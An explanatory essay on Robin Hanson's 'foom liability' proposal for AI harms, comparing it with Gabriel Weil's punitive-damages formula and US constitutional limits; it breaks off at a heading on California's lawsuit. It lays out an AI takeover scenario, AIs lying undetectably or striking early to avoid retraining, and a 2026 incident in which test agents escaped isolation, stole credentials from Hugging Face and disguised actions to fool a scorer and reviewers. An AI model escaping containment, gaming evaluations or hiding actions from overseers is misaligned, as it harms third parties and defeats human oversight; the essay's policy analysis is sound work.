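# Robin Hanson's foom liability proposal: strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance for AI developers

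## What problem was Hanson trying to solve, and with which legal tools?

Foom liability is a rule that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in April 2023 for harm caused by artificial intelligence. If an AI system hurt someone, its developer would have to pay no matter how careful the developer had been, and would owe more the more closely the accident resembled an AI takeover. Developers would also have to carry insurance to prove they could pay. "Foom" is slang for the takeover Hanson had in mind, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can stop it.

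Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, had been arguing about foom for well over a decade. He argued at first with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once shared a blog with him and thinks advanced AI will most likely kill everyone. The argument reached a much larger public in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. On 3 March, Hanson (2023) complained in *AI risk, again* that his Twitter feed was full of people who called releasing models like ChatGPT irresponsible and wanted regulators to slow or stop AI until researchers had learned to control it.

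### The calls for a pause

Within three weeks, an open letter made that demand formally. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. Hanson later described this as a moratorium on "AI research progress", which is broader than what the signatories wanted. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that research in general could continue, as could products already on the market. The letter also called on policymakers to develop "liability for AI-caused harm", among other measures, without specifying what kind, so liability had support on both sides of the debate over a pause.

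Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. Business Insider reported that he thought it did not go far enough, and in TIME on 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown. He argued that people in other fields can learn from failure and try again, but that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. This argument poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to use liability law, because courts act only after something has gone wrong.

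Hanson replied to both demands on 14 April in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette. He opposed a moratorium. He thinks the most likely future resembles "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, change is rapid but gradual, and law and competition push suppliers to give customers what they want. Suppliers test their systems in detail because testing is cheap and they are already held responsible for the damage and embarrassment their products cause. If a system picks up the wrong values, its maker and customers bear most of the loss, so they have good reason to look for problems early. The worst failures in this scenario resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which harm the people involved but usually don't threaten anyone else.

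Hanson made an exception where such failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. He wrote that "we should plausibly extend liability law to cover such cases", and maybe require insurance too. Economists call this harm an externality. It falls on people outside the transaction, so the seller has too little reason to prevent it.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people share Yudkowsky's worries, one commenter on *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023* traced the real disagreement to Hanson's assumption that makers roughly choose their AIs' values. The commenter thought current technology comes nowhere near allowing that. Another replied that ChatGPT's behaviour showed makers already doing it. Liability can help in either case, because a developer who cannot choose an AI's values can still decide whether to release it.

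Within a week, Hanson turned the exception into a rule in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). He almost certainly published it on 20 April, because the ID of a tweet in which Yudkowsky commented on the idea encodes a time shortly before 11:30 that evening, US Eastern time, and Hanson added the comment to his post at 7 a.m. A LessWrong post with the same title describes the proposal as partly a response to the calls for a pause, which fits the timing.

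### What would have to happen for foom

Before he proposes anything, Hanson takes the scenario apart. For foom to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Someone gives an AI system the task of improving itself.
2. The system finds an innovation for that task which stays secret.
3. The innovation is huge.
4. It works across a very wide range of tasks.
5. It goes on producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude of ability.
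6. The system somehow becomes an agent, something that pursues goals instead of serving as a tool.
7. Its values and actions cover a wide scope.
8. Its values change radically as it grows.
9. Its owners notice nothing worrying, or do nothing about it, until the system can hide its plans or take control of itself and resist them.

After that, the system keeps growing and, acting on its new values, kills everyone. This scenario depends on some apparent details, such as secrecy. If the trick got out, many projects could use it at once, and no single one would pull ahead of the rest of the world combined.

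In a passage of his Quillette essay quoted in the LessWrong linkpost, Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent". He argued that sudden large advances in technology are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features is rarer still. He also said it is not obvious that capable AIs turn into agents or that their values typically change as they grow, and he doubted that owners who heavily test a very profitable system would miss such a change.

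He bases the first of these claims on the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he asks how "lumpy" progress usually is, meaning how much of it arrives in a few big jumps. He says that a plot of the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive since about 1800 is pretty smooth. Citations of academic papers are also not very lumpy in any field, since the most-cited papers collect a fairly small share of the total. On this view, progress in AI should follow the same pattern as progress in other technologies.

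The length of the list also accounts for much of Hanson's low estimate. Nine independent premises with an even chance each would all come true about once in 500 tries, so Hanson can put the odds at "much less than one percent" without thinking any single step absurd. But the steps may not be independent. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the linkpost thought that sudden advances and broadly useful ones were quite correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would make fast progress anyway. A commenter on LessWrong thought the premise that an AI's values change during its growth was unnecessary, because they could be bad from the start. Either change to the list would raise the odds, though neither commenter said by how much.

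Another reason to be wary of the one percent figure is that Hanson also guessed in the 2019 interview that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much less plausible. An advantage of his liability rule is that it doesn't depend on that figure.

### A rule for people who disagree about the risk

Hanson writes that he is less worried than some about AI doom, but he does not like policy to be sensitive to "my or anyone else's risk estimates". He wants what he calls a robust policy, one that should promote total welfare over a wide range of assumptions. For foom, such a policy would bring large benefits if the risk is high and impose low costs if it is low.

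A moratorium does badly by this standard, because six months without new models imposes the same burden whether or not the danger is real. Under Hanson's proposal, developers would pay damages only when an AI has hurt someone in a foom-like way. They would pay a lot if AI systems do tend to deceive their owners and fight them for control, since such accidents would then occur, and little otherwise.

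Liability for small accidents can help prevent a real takeover only if the two are connected, and Hanson connects them through near misses. He reasons that foom is a very specific scenario, so for every event that fits it completely, there should be many that fit it only partly. An AI might try and fail to hide its plans or take control, or it might take control but have abilities too narrow to do existential damage. If developers have to pay for near misses, and pay more for closer ones, the precautions they take against them should also guard against the full disaster.

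Hanson offered all this as a compromise. People who agreed that some such rule was prudent could limit their dispute to two numbers in a damages formula, and even Yudkowsky said he could see the rule helping if the whole world enforced it. They would still disagree about the risk, and someone who finds foom absurd will want both numbers as low as possible. But two sides can compromise more easily on a number than on whether to shut down an industry. The dispute over a shutdown has not ended, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

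Insurance is the least "robust" part of the proposal. A developer has to arrange cover before anything has gone wrong, and so pays something even if nothing ever does. The premium depends on insurers' estimates of the risk, so the proposal still relies partly on such estimates.

### Four tools from accident law

Every piece of the proposal already exists in ordinary law. It draws on tort law, which covers most lawsuits between private parties over wrongs other than broken contracts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has his own proposal for AI liability, explains the basics in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The normal remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant, in theory, to leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened.

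The law judges familiar activities such as driving by a negligence standard. A driver who hits someone owes damages only if he took too little care. Courts apply this test narrowly. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a driver ran someone over with his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. This works tolerably for cars because everyone knows roughly what careful driving is.

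Nobody knows that about AI. Weil describes a developer that does all the standard safety work before a release, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. Under a negligence rule, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

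Strict liability fills this gap. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Hanson would extend this rule to foom-like harms because courts cannot easily judge the proper level of care. Under strict liability, the developer makes that judgment instead, with its own money at stake. The developer also has to weigh the risk of harm when deciding whether to train or release the system at all, a decision that negligence law mostly does not address.

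Punitive damages, which are money owed beyond the victim's loss, address harms that often go unpenalized. Suppose each of a firm's accidents does $1 million of harm, and victims sue successfully one time in four. The firm then pays an average of $250,000 per accident, and will spend on prevention as if each accident did only that much harm. If courts award four times the harm, the average payment rises to $1 million.

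This is an economist's view of punitive damages, and current American law only partly reflects it. A plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to win them, as Weil notes on AXRP, and the Constitution's due process clause limits how far the punitive part may exceed the compensatory part. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, law-and-economics scholars have long criticised the malice requirement because it gets in the way of efficient deterrence. Hanson would attach punitive damages to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so his rule would need a change in the law.

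Strict liability and punitive damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth $10 million loses the same $10 million whether its product does $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Hanson would therefore require people at substantial risk of liability to show in advance that they could pay, normally by holding insurance, as many places already require of car owners. (His *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes a different kind of insurance, in which workers would buy assets that pay out if automation suddenly takes most jobs.) For AI the sums could be enormous, and the first reaction in the LessWrong post was that foom liability would come close to a total ban on advanced AI.

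### Unfamiliar or dangerous?

Hanson describes strict liability as the standard for unfamiliar actions, where proper care is hard to judge. A commenter on his blog objected that the law reserves it for inherently dangerous actions. The commenter argued that applying it to everything unfamiliar would be a tax on innovation, one that would have fallen on the first builder to use prestressed concrete.

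The commenter is mostly right about the law. The legal category is "abnormally dangerous" activities, which Weil explains as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when people carry them out carefully. Hanson's version has some basis, since being uncommon is part of the test, but it isn't enough on its own.

If strict liability is for dangerous things, then applying it to AI means deciding that AI is dangerous. AI would be treated more harshly than other new software because some people think it might kill everyone. The rule was supposed to be insensitive to anyone's risk estimate, but adopting it would mean siding with the people who think the risk is high.

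Hanson replied that if near misses as he defines them are rare, such lawsuits will be too, and their effect on the industry will be modest. This answers the complaint about cost but not the one about neutrality. He might say that a policy can favor one side slightly and still be robust, so long as the burden is small.

Whether the proposal is cheap, though, depends on what counts as a near miss, and Hanson's definition is wide. When another reader asked about it, he replied, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, that a near miss is any event in which one party hurts another whom it had a duty not to hurt, an AI mediates the hurt, and at least one of eight listed factors is present. Two of these factors are that the system is agentic and that it handles a wide scope of tasks. One commenter on the linkpost already thought in 2023 that agentic AIs had arrived. The objector was worried about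 mundane failures, such as a self-driving car running someone over, and some of those would meet this definition. Suits therefore need not be rare, and the burden depends on how much one or two very common factors add to an ordinary award.

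## How would the damages be calculated?

Hanson's rule multiplies the damages once for every foom-like condition that helped cause the harm. The formula in *Foom Liability* is:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, that goes on top of the harm. F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to causing the harm:

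1. The AI system was improving itself.
2. It was agentic.
3. It handled a wide scope of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property from someone other than its owners.

Most of these conditions come from the foom scenario. Hanson added theft and left out the secrecy and size of the innovation, perhaps because a court could not easily judge those from a single accident.

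The formula applies only to near misses in Hanson's sense, in which an AI has actually hurt someone and at least one of the conditions is present. If an AI tries to take over a data centre and fails without hurting anyone, its developer owes no damages. A commenter on LessWrong objected that liability is for harms and not for risks, so a near miss without a victim gives nobody grounds to sue. That is correct, but Hanson's rule already requires a victim. The commenter's objection became much weaker after another participant quoted this requirement.

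The formula does give D = M when H and N are both zero, but it applies only if someone has been harmed, since otherwise there is no case. This answers a commenter's objection on Hanson's blog that a positive M makes everyone owe money before they have done anything.

Hanson left M and F open, so the values in any worked example are only illustrative. Take M = $10 million and an accident that does $5 million of harm:

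| Conditions (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $45 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $135 million |
| 4 | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| 8 | $3.84 billion | about $98 billion |

The victims lose the same $5 million in every row. Someone who finds foom far-fetched could pick F = 1.1 and M = $100,000, and then the damages would be only about $11 million even for an accident that met all eight conditions.

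Hanson doesn't derive the exponent, but it can be loosely connected to his reason for wanting punitive damages, which is that many harms go unpenalized. By that reasoning, a multiplier of 16 suits a kind of accident that courts penalize one time in sixteen. The multiplier should rise as accidents become more foom-like, because accidents that involve deception are presumably harder to catch and nobody can penalize a completed takeover. But nothing shows that each condition halves the chance of a penalty, or that all eight change it equally.

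### Who would receive the money

If victims received the whole award in the $3.84 billion case, they would profit greatly from being hurt by an AI. Hanson addressed this on 9 June 2024 by adding a sentence to his post, which says that victims should receive not much more than D and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". But D is the whole award, so nothing would be left over. He seems to have meant H, the harm itself.

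Hanson did not name a recipient for the punitive damages. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses putting a portion of them into an AI safety fund, which would need legislation.

If the award is split so that victims receive only H, they gain nothing by proving that the AI deceived its owners or fought them for control. This is expensive to prove, and the developer holds most of the evidence. So the "not much more" that victims receive on top of H probably has to be enough to pay for the lawyers and experts.

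### Counting the conditions

Weil told AXRP that many of the criteria are not really binary, and that a system might be "sorta kinda self-improving". An example would be a model that writes part of the code for training its successor. In the accident above, with F = 2, counting this as the eighth condition would add $1.92 billion to the damages. A court could count it as half a condition, which would multiply the damages by about 1.4 instead of 2, but someone would have to choose the fraction.

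Weil also doubts that the conditions deserve equal weight. Hanson's formula gives an AI's fighting its owners for control the same weight as its ability to handle many tasks, although the first is central to foom and the second is a feature customers want. Some conditions also overlap. An AI whose values have changed may well deceive its owners to escape them, meeting three conditions through what is arguably one failure.

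Negligent monitoring is an odd item on the list. Hanson chose strict liability because courts cannot easily judge the proper level of care, yet this item requires them to judge it. The developer is liable either way, but a finding of negligence doubles the damages if F = 2.

As of 2026, most leading models meet at least two of the conditions. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls foundation models, the large models behind today's leading AI systems, some of the most general-purpose technologies ever devised, and notes that they increasingly work as agents. If courts counted both conditions whenever they were present, the multiplier in every suit over such a model would start at F².

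The damages therefore depend heavily on how a court reads Hanson's phrase "contributed to causing harm". Suppose an AI agent that books freight cancels another company's shipment by mistake and costs it $50,000. A careful court would count the system's agency, since a program that only answered questions could not have cancelled anything. It would leave out wide scope, because the system's ability to write poetry and diagnose diseases played no part. Even with only agency counted, if M = $10 million and F = 2, the developer owes $20.1 million, about 400 times the loss, for a mistake that has little to do with foom.

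Cutting M to $10,000 would bring this down to $120,000. But a high M is useful when an accident is small yet alarming. If an AI that meets all eight conditions does $1,000 of damage before its owners stop it, the developer owes $2.56 billion with the high M and only $2.8 million with the low one. No single value of M suits both cases. It would probably be better to drop agency and wide scope from the trigger, so that the rule would cover an accident only if it met at least one of the more worrying conditions.

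The damages also depend on whether courts count related events as one accident or several. A commenter on Hanson's blog imagined an AI that buys up property during market chaos in Los Angeles, while contaminated water drives people out of Seattle. Suppose each event does $5 million of harm and two conditions contributed to each, with none in common. With M = $10 million and F = 2, the developer owes $120 million if courts treat the events as two accidents and $320 million if they treat them as one accident with four conditions. But if all four conditions contributed to both events, treating them as two accidents raises the total to $480 million, so the developer would want them combined and the victims would want them separated. The commenter also worried that AIs might learn to spread the conditions among several agents, which would then be harder to shut off.

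Responsibility may also be split among companies, since one might train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. Weil said on AXRP that a victim could potentially sue all of them, and that in most states each liable company can be made to pay the full judgment and then seek contributions from the others. Hanson's formula gives one total but no way to divide it. A company that built an agentic model could fairly object to paying double because the seller failed to monitor the model.

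### Weil's formula

Weil would start from the catastrophe and work back to the accident. He estimates how much harm the developer risked that no court could ever make it pay for, either because the sum would be too large for any insurer or because no court would be left. Then he charges the developer for that risk in the cases that do reach court. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives his formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

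S = U × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

U is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning each possible catastrophe's cost multiplied by its probability. (Weil writes this as N, but Hanson uses N for something else.) CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the expected harm for which victims could collect compensation. CP divided by CT is the plaintiff's share of the ordinary harm.

EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how closely the uninsurable risk follows ordinary harm. If precautions that halve the expected injury to this plaintiff also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all ordinary harms, so a plaintiff whose injury is more closely tied to the catastrophe than average collects more.

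Weil's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Suppose training and deploying this system carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. This figure leaves out future generations. Suppose also that the patients' expected losses total $100 million. A patient who lost $1 million would then collect 1% of the $80 billion, or $800 million, if the injury had average elasticity, and $400 million if it had half the average elasticity.

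The elasticity term gives Weil's formula an advantage. Under Hanson's rule, a developer saves money by preventing any accident that meets the trigger, whether or not the precaution makes a takeover less likely. Under Weil's, the punitive bill falls only if U falls, unless the developer manages to prevent every compensable harm. In a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil agreed that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe, and said the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity for that reason. (Whether smaller accidents come first at all is a separate question.)

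Weil defines CT as an expected figure, but he also suggests that juries could in practice use the harm the system actually did. The two figures can differ a lot. Suppose the clinical-trial system had a one-in-ten chance of causing any compensable harm. If the patients share $80 billion whenever such harm occurs, the developer's average bill is $8 billion. For the average to be $80 billion, the patients would have to share $800 billion.

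U is much harder to estimate. Weil proposes that testers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. Adding up these estimates would give a minimum, since the testers might miss some ways. The jury would have to ask what a reasonable developer should have estimated when it trained or released the system, without raising the figure because an accident later happened.

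Experts disagree widely about that number. At one in a billion, the developer in the example owes $80 million, and at one in a thousand it owes $80 trillion. Hanson designed his rule to work without settling such questions, while Weil's formula would make them a central issue at trial. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That argument works for random errors, but it would fail if jurors as a group greatly overestimated or underestimated the risk of extinction, which seems quite likely.

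### A fixed formula or the jury's judgment

Weil recalls discussing the formula with Hanson, and took Hanson's aim to be limiting the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that the formula would do so. He finds the exponent fairly arbitrary, and he thinks that applying the eight conditions would bring back much of the discretion. He also says that the result is only loosely correlated with how much harm the developer risked, which he thinks is what matters. He would rather base damages on a rough estimate of that harm.

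Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that people might spend a year looking for a compromise, a formula that approximates Weil's but leaves juries very little to decide. It would be less accurate than Weil's but more predictable. In the draft post *Why I like AI doom liability*, he notes that nobody knows how to make that tradeoff, and that Hanson's version is a bit more predictable but may not be very predictable in practice.

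Weil thought such a formula would be very valuable if someone could find one. He said judges probably wouldn't order juries to follow it, but experts could testify about it and a legislature could write it into a statute. Filan compared such a statute to mandatory minimum sentences in criminal law, which he thinks judges tend to dislike. Weil agreed that such a crude rule would not work for AI.

Weil's signs of a high U include deception, resistance to shutdown, breadth of capabilities and a capacity for self-modification, and most of these are also on Hanson's list. A legislature could keep Hanson's checklist and give each condition its own multiplier, based on how much that condition raises the estimated risk of catastrophe. For example, fighting for control might triple the damages, while wide scope might add a tenth. Experts would still disagree about the multipliers, but they would argue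 about them once, before any accident, rather than in every trial.

### What American law allows

Neither formula fits current American law, which requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harms that never happened, and that courts cannot relax the malice requirement for AI alone. He thinks legislation is the more likely route.

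A legislature could change those rules, but the Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had also won $1 million in compensation from an insurer that refused to settle claims over a car accident. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that the limit may be as low as one to one when compensation is substantial.

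Hanson's formula quickly exceeds that limit. In the $5 million accident with F = 2, the punitive part is five times the harm if one condition applies, eleven times if two apply and 767 times if all eight apply. To keep the punitive part within nine times the harm when all eight apply, F could be no higher than about 1.33, even if M were negligible. At that limit, the developer would owe about $50 million in total instead of $3.84 billion.

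The Utah court had justified the $145 million partly by saying that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. This is essentially Hanson's reason for punitive damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that it had little to do with the actual harm. The Court did repeat an earlier remark that a higher ratio might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect, so it did not rule the argument out entirely. A published formula would also help address the Court's concern that vague instructions let juries act on their biases against big businesses and deprive defendants of fair notice.

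Weil's formula faces a different limit, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that courts weighing potential harm may consider only potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's $80 billion is potential harm to people outside the lawsuit. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million extinction risk amounts to $10 of expected harm to a single plaintiff.

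A jury may still treat danger to the public as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. Hanson's conditions fit a little better in judging reprehensibility, because courts already ask whether a harm resulted from deceit, although they mean deceit by the defendant rather than by its software.

When one accident has many victims, the Constitution may limit their combined awards too. Byron Stier, in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* (2025), argues that each plaintiff may collect only a share of the total punitive damages, since the others can also sue. He wants judges to multiply an award by the number of claimants and reduce it if the total would be grossly excessive. Weil's formula already divides a fixed total. Hanson's would need M to apply only once per accident. Otherwise, with M = $10 million, F = 2 and N = 4, a thousand victims suing separately would collect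 $160 billion from M alone.

Recent rulings leave some room for punitive damages to exceed compensatory damages. Massachusetts's top court accepted punitive damages of seven times an $8 million compensatory award in April 2026, after the trial judge had cut them from $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Mass. Top Court Upholds $56 Million Damages Award Against Philip Morris* (2026). Monsanto (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that appeals courts are split over whether punitive damages may exceed a substantial compensatory award. The Court's order in *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson* (2026) sent that case back in light of another ruling and left the question open. States can set tighter limits. Texas caps punitive damages by statute, and courts there must calculate the cap from each defendant's own share of the economic damages, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme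 Court Holds Exemplary-Damages Cap Applies* (2026).

Hanson's 2024 addition may offer a way around some of this. If most of D is to go to someone other than the victims, a legislature could make that part a civil penalty payable to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the penalty might not have to stay within a single-digit multiple of one plaintiff's loss. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a punitive award and a civil penalty from two verdicts in March 2026. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, half of it punitive, in a suit over harm to a user's mental health. A day earlier, New Mexico had won $375 million in civil penalties from Meta for misleading consumers and endangering children.

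## Would penalties for smaller AI harms prevent a takeover?

No court could punish a developer for a completed takeover, so foom liability has to penalize near misses instead. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson expects near misses to be far more common than takeovers, and he expects developers' precautions against near misses to make a takeover less likely too.

This argument depends on near misses being common enough for developers to worry about paying for them, and on near misses having the same causes as takeovers. If capable AIs never fail in small ways, developers have little to fear from the rule. If small failures have different causes from takeovers, the money developers spend preventing them won't help prevent a takeover.

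### How common would near misses be?

Simple arithmetic supports Hanson if each step towards a takeover is unlikely. If the nine premises of his foom scenario were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, then for every case in which all nine did, there would be nine near misses in which exactly eight did and 36 in which exactly seven did. If each premise had only one chance in ten, exactly eight would come true 81 times as often as all nine. But if each had nine chances in ten, the two outcomes would be equally common. So people who think foom is nearly inevitable have the least reason to expect near misses, though they most want protection from it.

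A commenter on Hanson's blog made a similar objection without the arithmetic. People who believe in foom, the commenter argued, assume a smart enough AI could outwit humans at every step. It would also know that its chances were improving quickly, so it would have no reason to attempt a takeover at even odds when a short wait would make success almost certain. The commenter agreed with Hanson that near misses were likely, but didn't think believers in foom would find the policy helpful.

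Yudkowsky has remarked that worldwide enforcement might make the rule useful. This is a concession from someone who expects no second chances, but he didn't explain it there. He may think some near misses would occur, or he may welcome anything that makes AI development more expensive. His condition is also demanding, because a developer in a country without the rule could build the same system and pay nothing for its near misses.

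On AXRP, Weil gave some reasons to expect an AI to act early and fail. It might care only about a narrow goal, such as finishing a clinical trial, and not mind being caught once the trial is over. A more ambitious AI might worry that its developer will retrain it and change its goals, so a risky attempt now could be better than waiting. Weil also pointed out that even if one system would never fail in a small way, a very similar one might. A developer that can't tell the two apart has reason to be careful with both.

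He doesn't think these reasons cover every case. He told AXRP that if some kinds of catastrophe have no near misses, liability won't give developers enough incentive to prevent them, and governments will need other policies. He told a commenter on LessWrong that what matters is whether decision-makers expect warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger.

The accidents don't have to happen, because developers only need to expect the penalties. If a legislature passed the rule in advance, developers might work so hard to avoid damages that nobody ever paid any. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, because juries vary and developers could then predict the average award. Weil agreed that more cases would be better for preventing catastrophe, but acknowledged that this sounds callous about the people hurt. Courts can't create the expectation as easily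 as a legislature, because they announce rules only by deciding cases, and a fast takeover might happen before they decide any.

But this makes the rule's effect depend on what each developer believes. One accident in the damages table would cost $3.84 billion. A developer that puts the chance of it at one in a hundred should be willing to spend up to $38.4 million to prevent it, while one that puts the chance at one in a million should spend no more than $3,840. Hanson wanted a policy that isn't sensitive to anyone's risk estimates, yet the developers who most underestimate the risk would respond to his rule the least. Weil's answer is to require insurance, which gives a more cautious company a say in the decision.

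Another commenter on the blog doubted that the rule would change anything even if near misses were common. If an accident convinced a developer that AI would probably kill everyone, the developer would have a much better reason to stop than a damages award. The commenter argued that the rule would therefore matter only for accidents that some people found alarming and others didn't, and suggested that the two groups instead make a "policy bet", agreeing now on events that would trigger tighter restrictions later.

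This is right about very high risks but not about small ones. Weil's example on AXRP is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making its developer $100 billion. The expected loss of life is again valued at $80 billion, against an expected profit of $50 billion. The gamble is bad for the world, but it is still very attractive to a developer who knows the odds.

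### Would the same precautions prevent both?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave an example of small and large harms that share a cause. If a developer lets an AI send emails without limits or monitoring, the AI could use them to run a phishing scam or to help start an engineered pandemic. Monitoring the emails guards against both. Isolating a system during tests and being able to shut it down quickly probably also guard against both small and large harms.

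Other precautions might remove only the visible failures. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever it catches the model lying. The model might become honest, or it might learn to tell only lies the developer can't detect. Either way, there would be fewer lawsuits, at least for a while. Weil put elasticity in his formula because of this problem, which he calls a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it.

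Preventing visible failures could even make things worse, because people learn from them. A commenter on Weil's LessWrong post wanted a policy that discourages disasters without discouraging the small, early accidents that warn of them. A liability rule can't quite do that, because it works by making accidents expensive.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In testimony to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, published on openparliament.ca, he called liability a useful tool that makes sense "on the way there", but said it would not remove the incentives to race for superintelligence. He also thought that industry-specific rules would be hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because a model that helps discover drugs can also help someone develop dangerous biological compounds.

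Hanson's rule avoids the problem with industry-specific rules because its conditions concern how the AI behaves, not what customers use it for. It does less to address the race between developers, since one that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars can treat even a billion-dollar award as a cost of getting there first. Weil said on AXRP that if a developer releases a system that looked safe given everything anyone could have known, no policy short of an outright ban would have prevented the result.

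### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. Its investigation later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

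*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives the personal view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the agents' behaviour. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. They already had a way to get the answers to their test, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Cotra had originally assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

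Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of her post offered a milder reading, that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and communicated and hid information because it helped. But that would not make them much less dangerous, because a takeover could start the same way.

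The attack meets Hanson's definition of a near miss, since an AI hurt an outside company and at least one of his eight conditions was present. It is harder to tell how many of the other conditions were present. The count below is only an illustration, because Hanson's rule is not law and no court has made findings about the attack.

| Condition | Did it contribute to the harm? |
|---|---|
| Self-improving | Probably not, although the agents shared what they learned |
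| Agentic | Yes |
| Wide scope of tasks | Doubtful, since the attack mainly required hacking skill |
| Intentional deception | Probably, since fooling the scorer was the main purpose |
| Negligent monitoring | California alleges it, but has not yet proved it |
| Values changing greatly | No clear evidence |
| Fighting its owners for control | Arguable, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but apparently for a better score |
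| Stealing non-owner property | Probably, since they used stolen credentials and accessed private data |

Agency, deception and theft count as three conditions, so if Hugging Face lost $5 million, with M = $10 million and F = 2 as before, OpenAI would owe $120 million. A finding of negligent monitoring would raise this to $240 million, and also finding that the agents fought for control would raise it to $480 million. These last two conditions are the most disputed, and they account for $360 million of the $480 million.

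The attack also shows that Weil was right to expect AIs with narrow goals to do serious harm before they are capable of a takeover. An AI waiting for the perfect moment to take over would not have attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. This is good evidence that near misses happen in 2026, but that may not stay true for long. Cotra noted that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky towards people, and she doubted there would be another warning this clear before it was too late.

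The attack also supports the idea of shared causes. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents disguised some of their actions. Cotra thinks they did this to fool the scorer, but the disguises also changed the records that a human reviewer would read. An AI that learned to cheat on a test could therefore use the same ability to hide from its owners. After the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. These measures should also help against worse failures.

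### California's lawsuit

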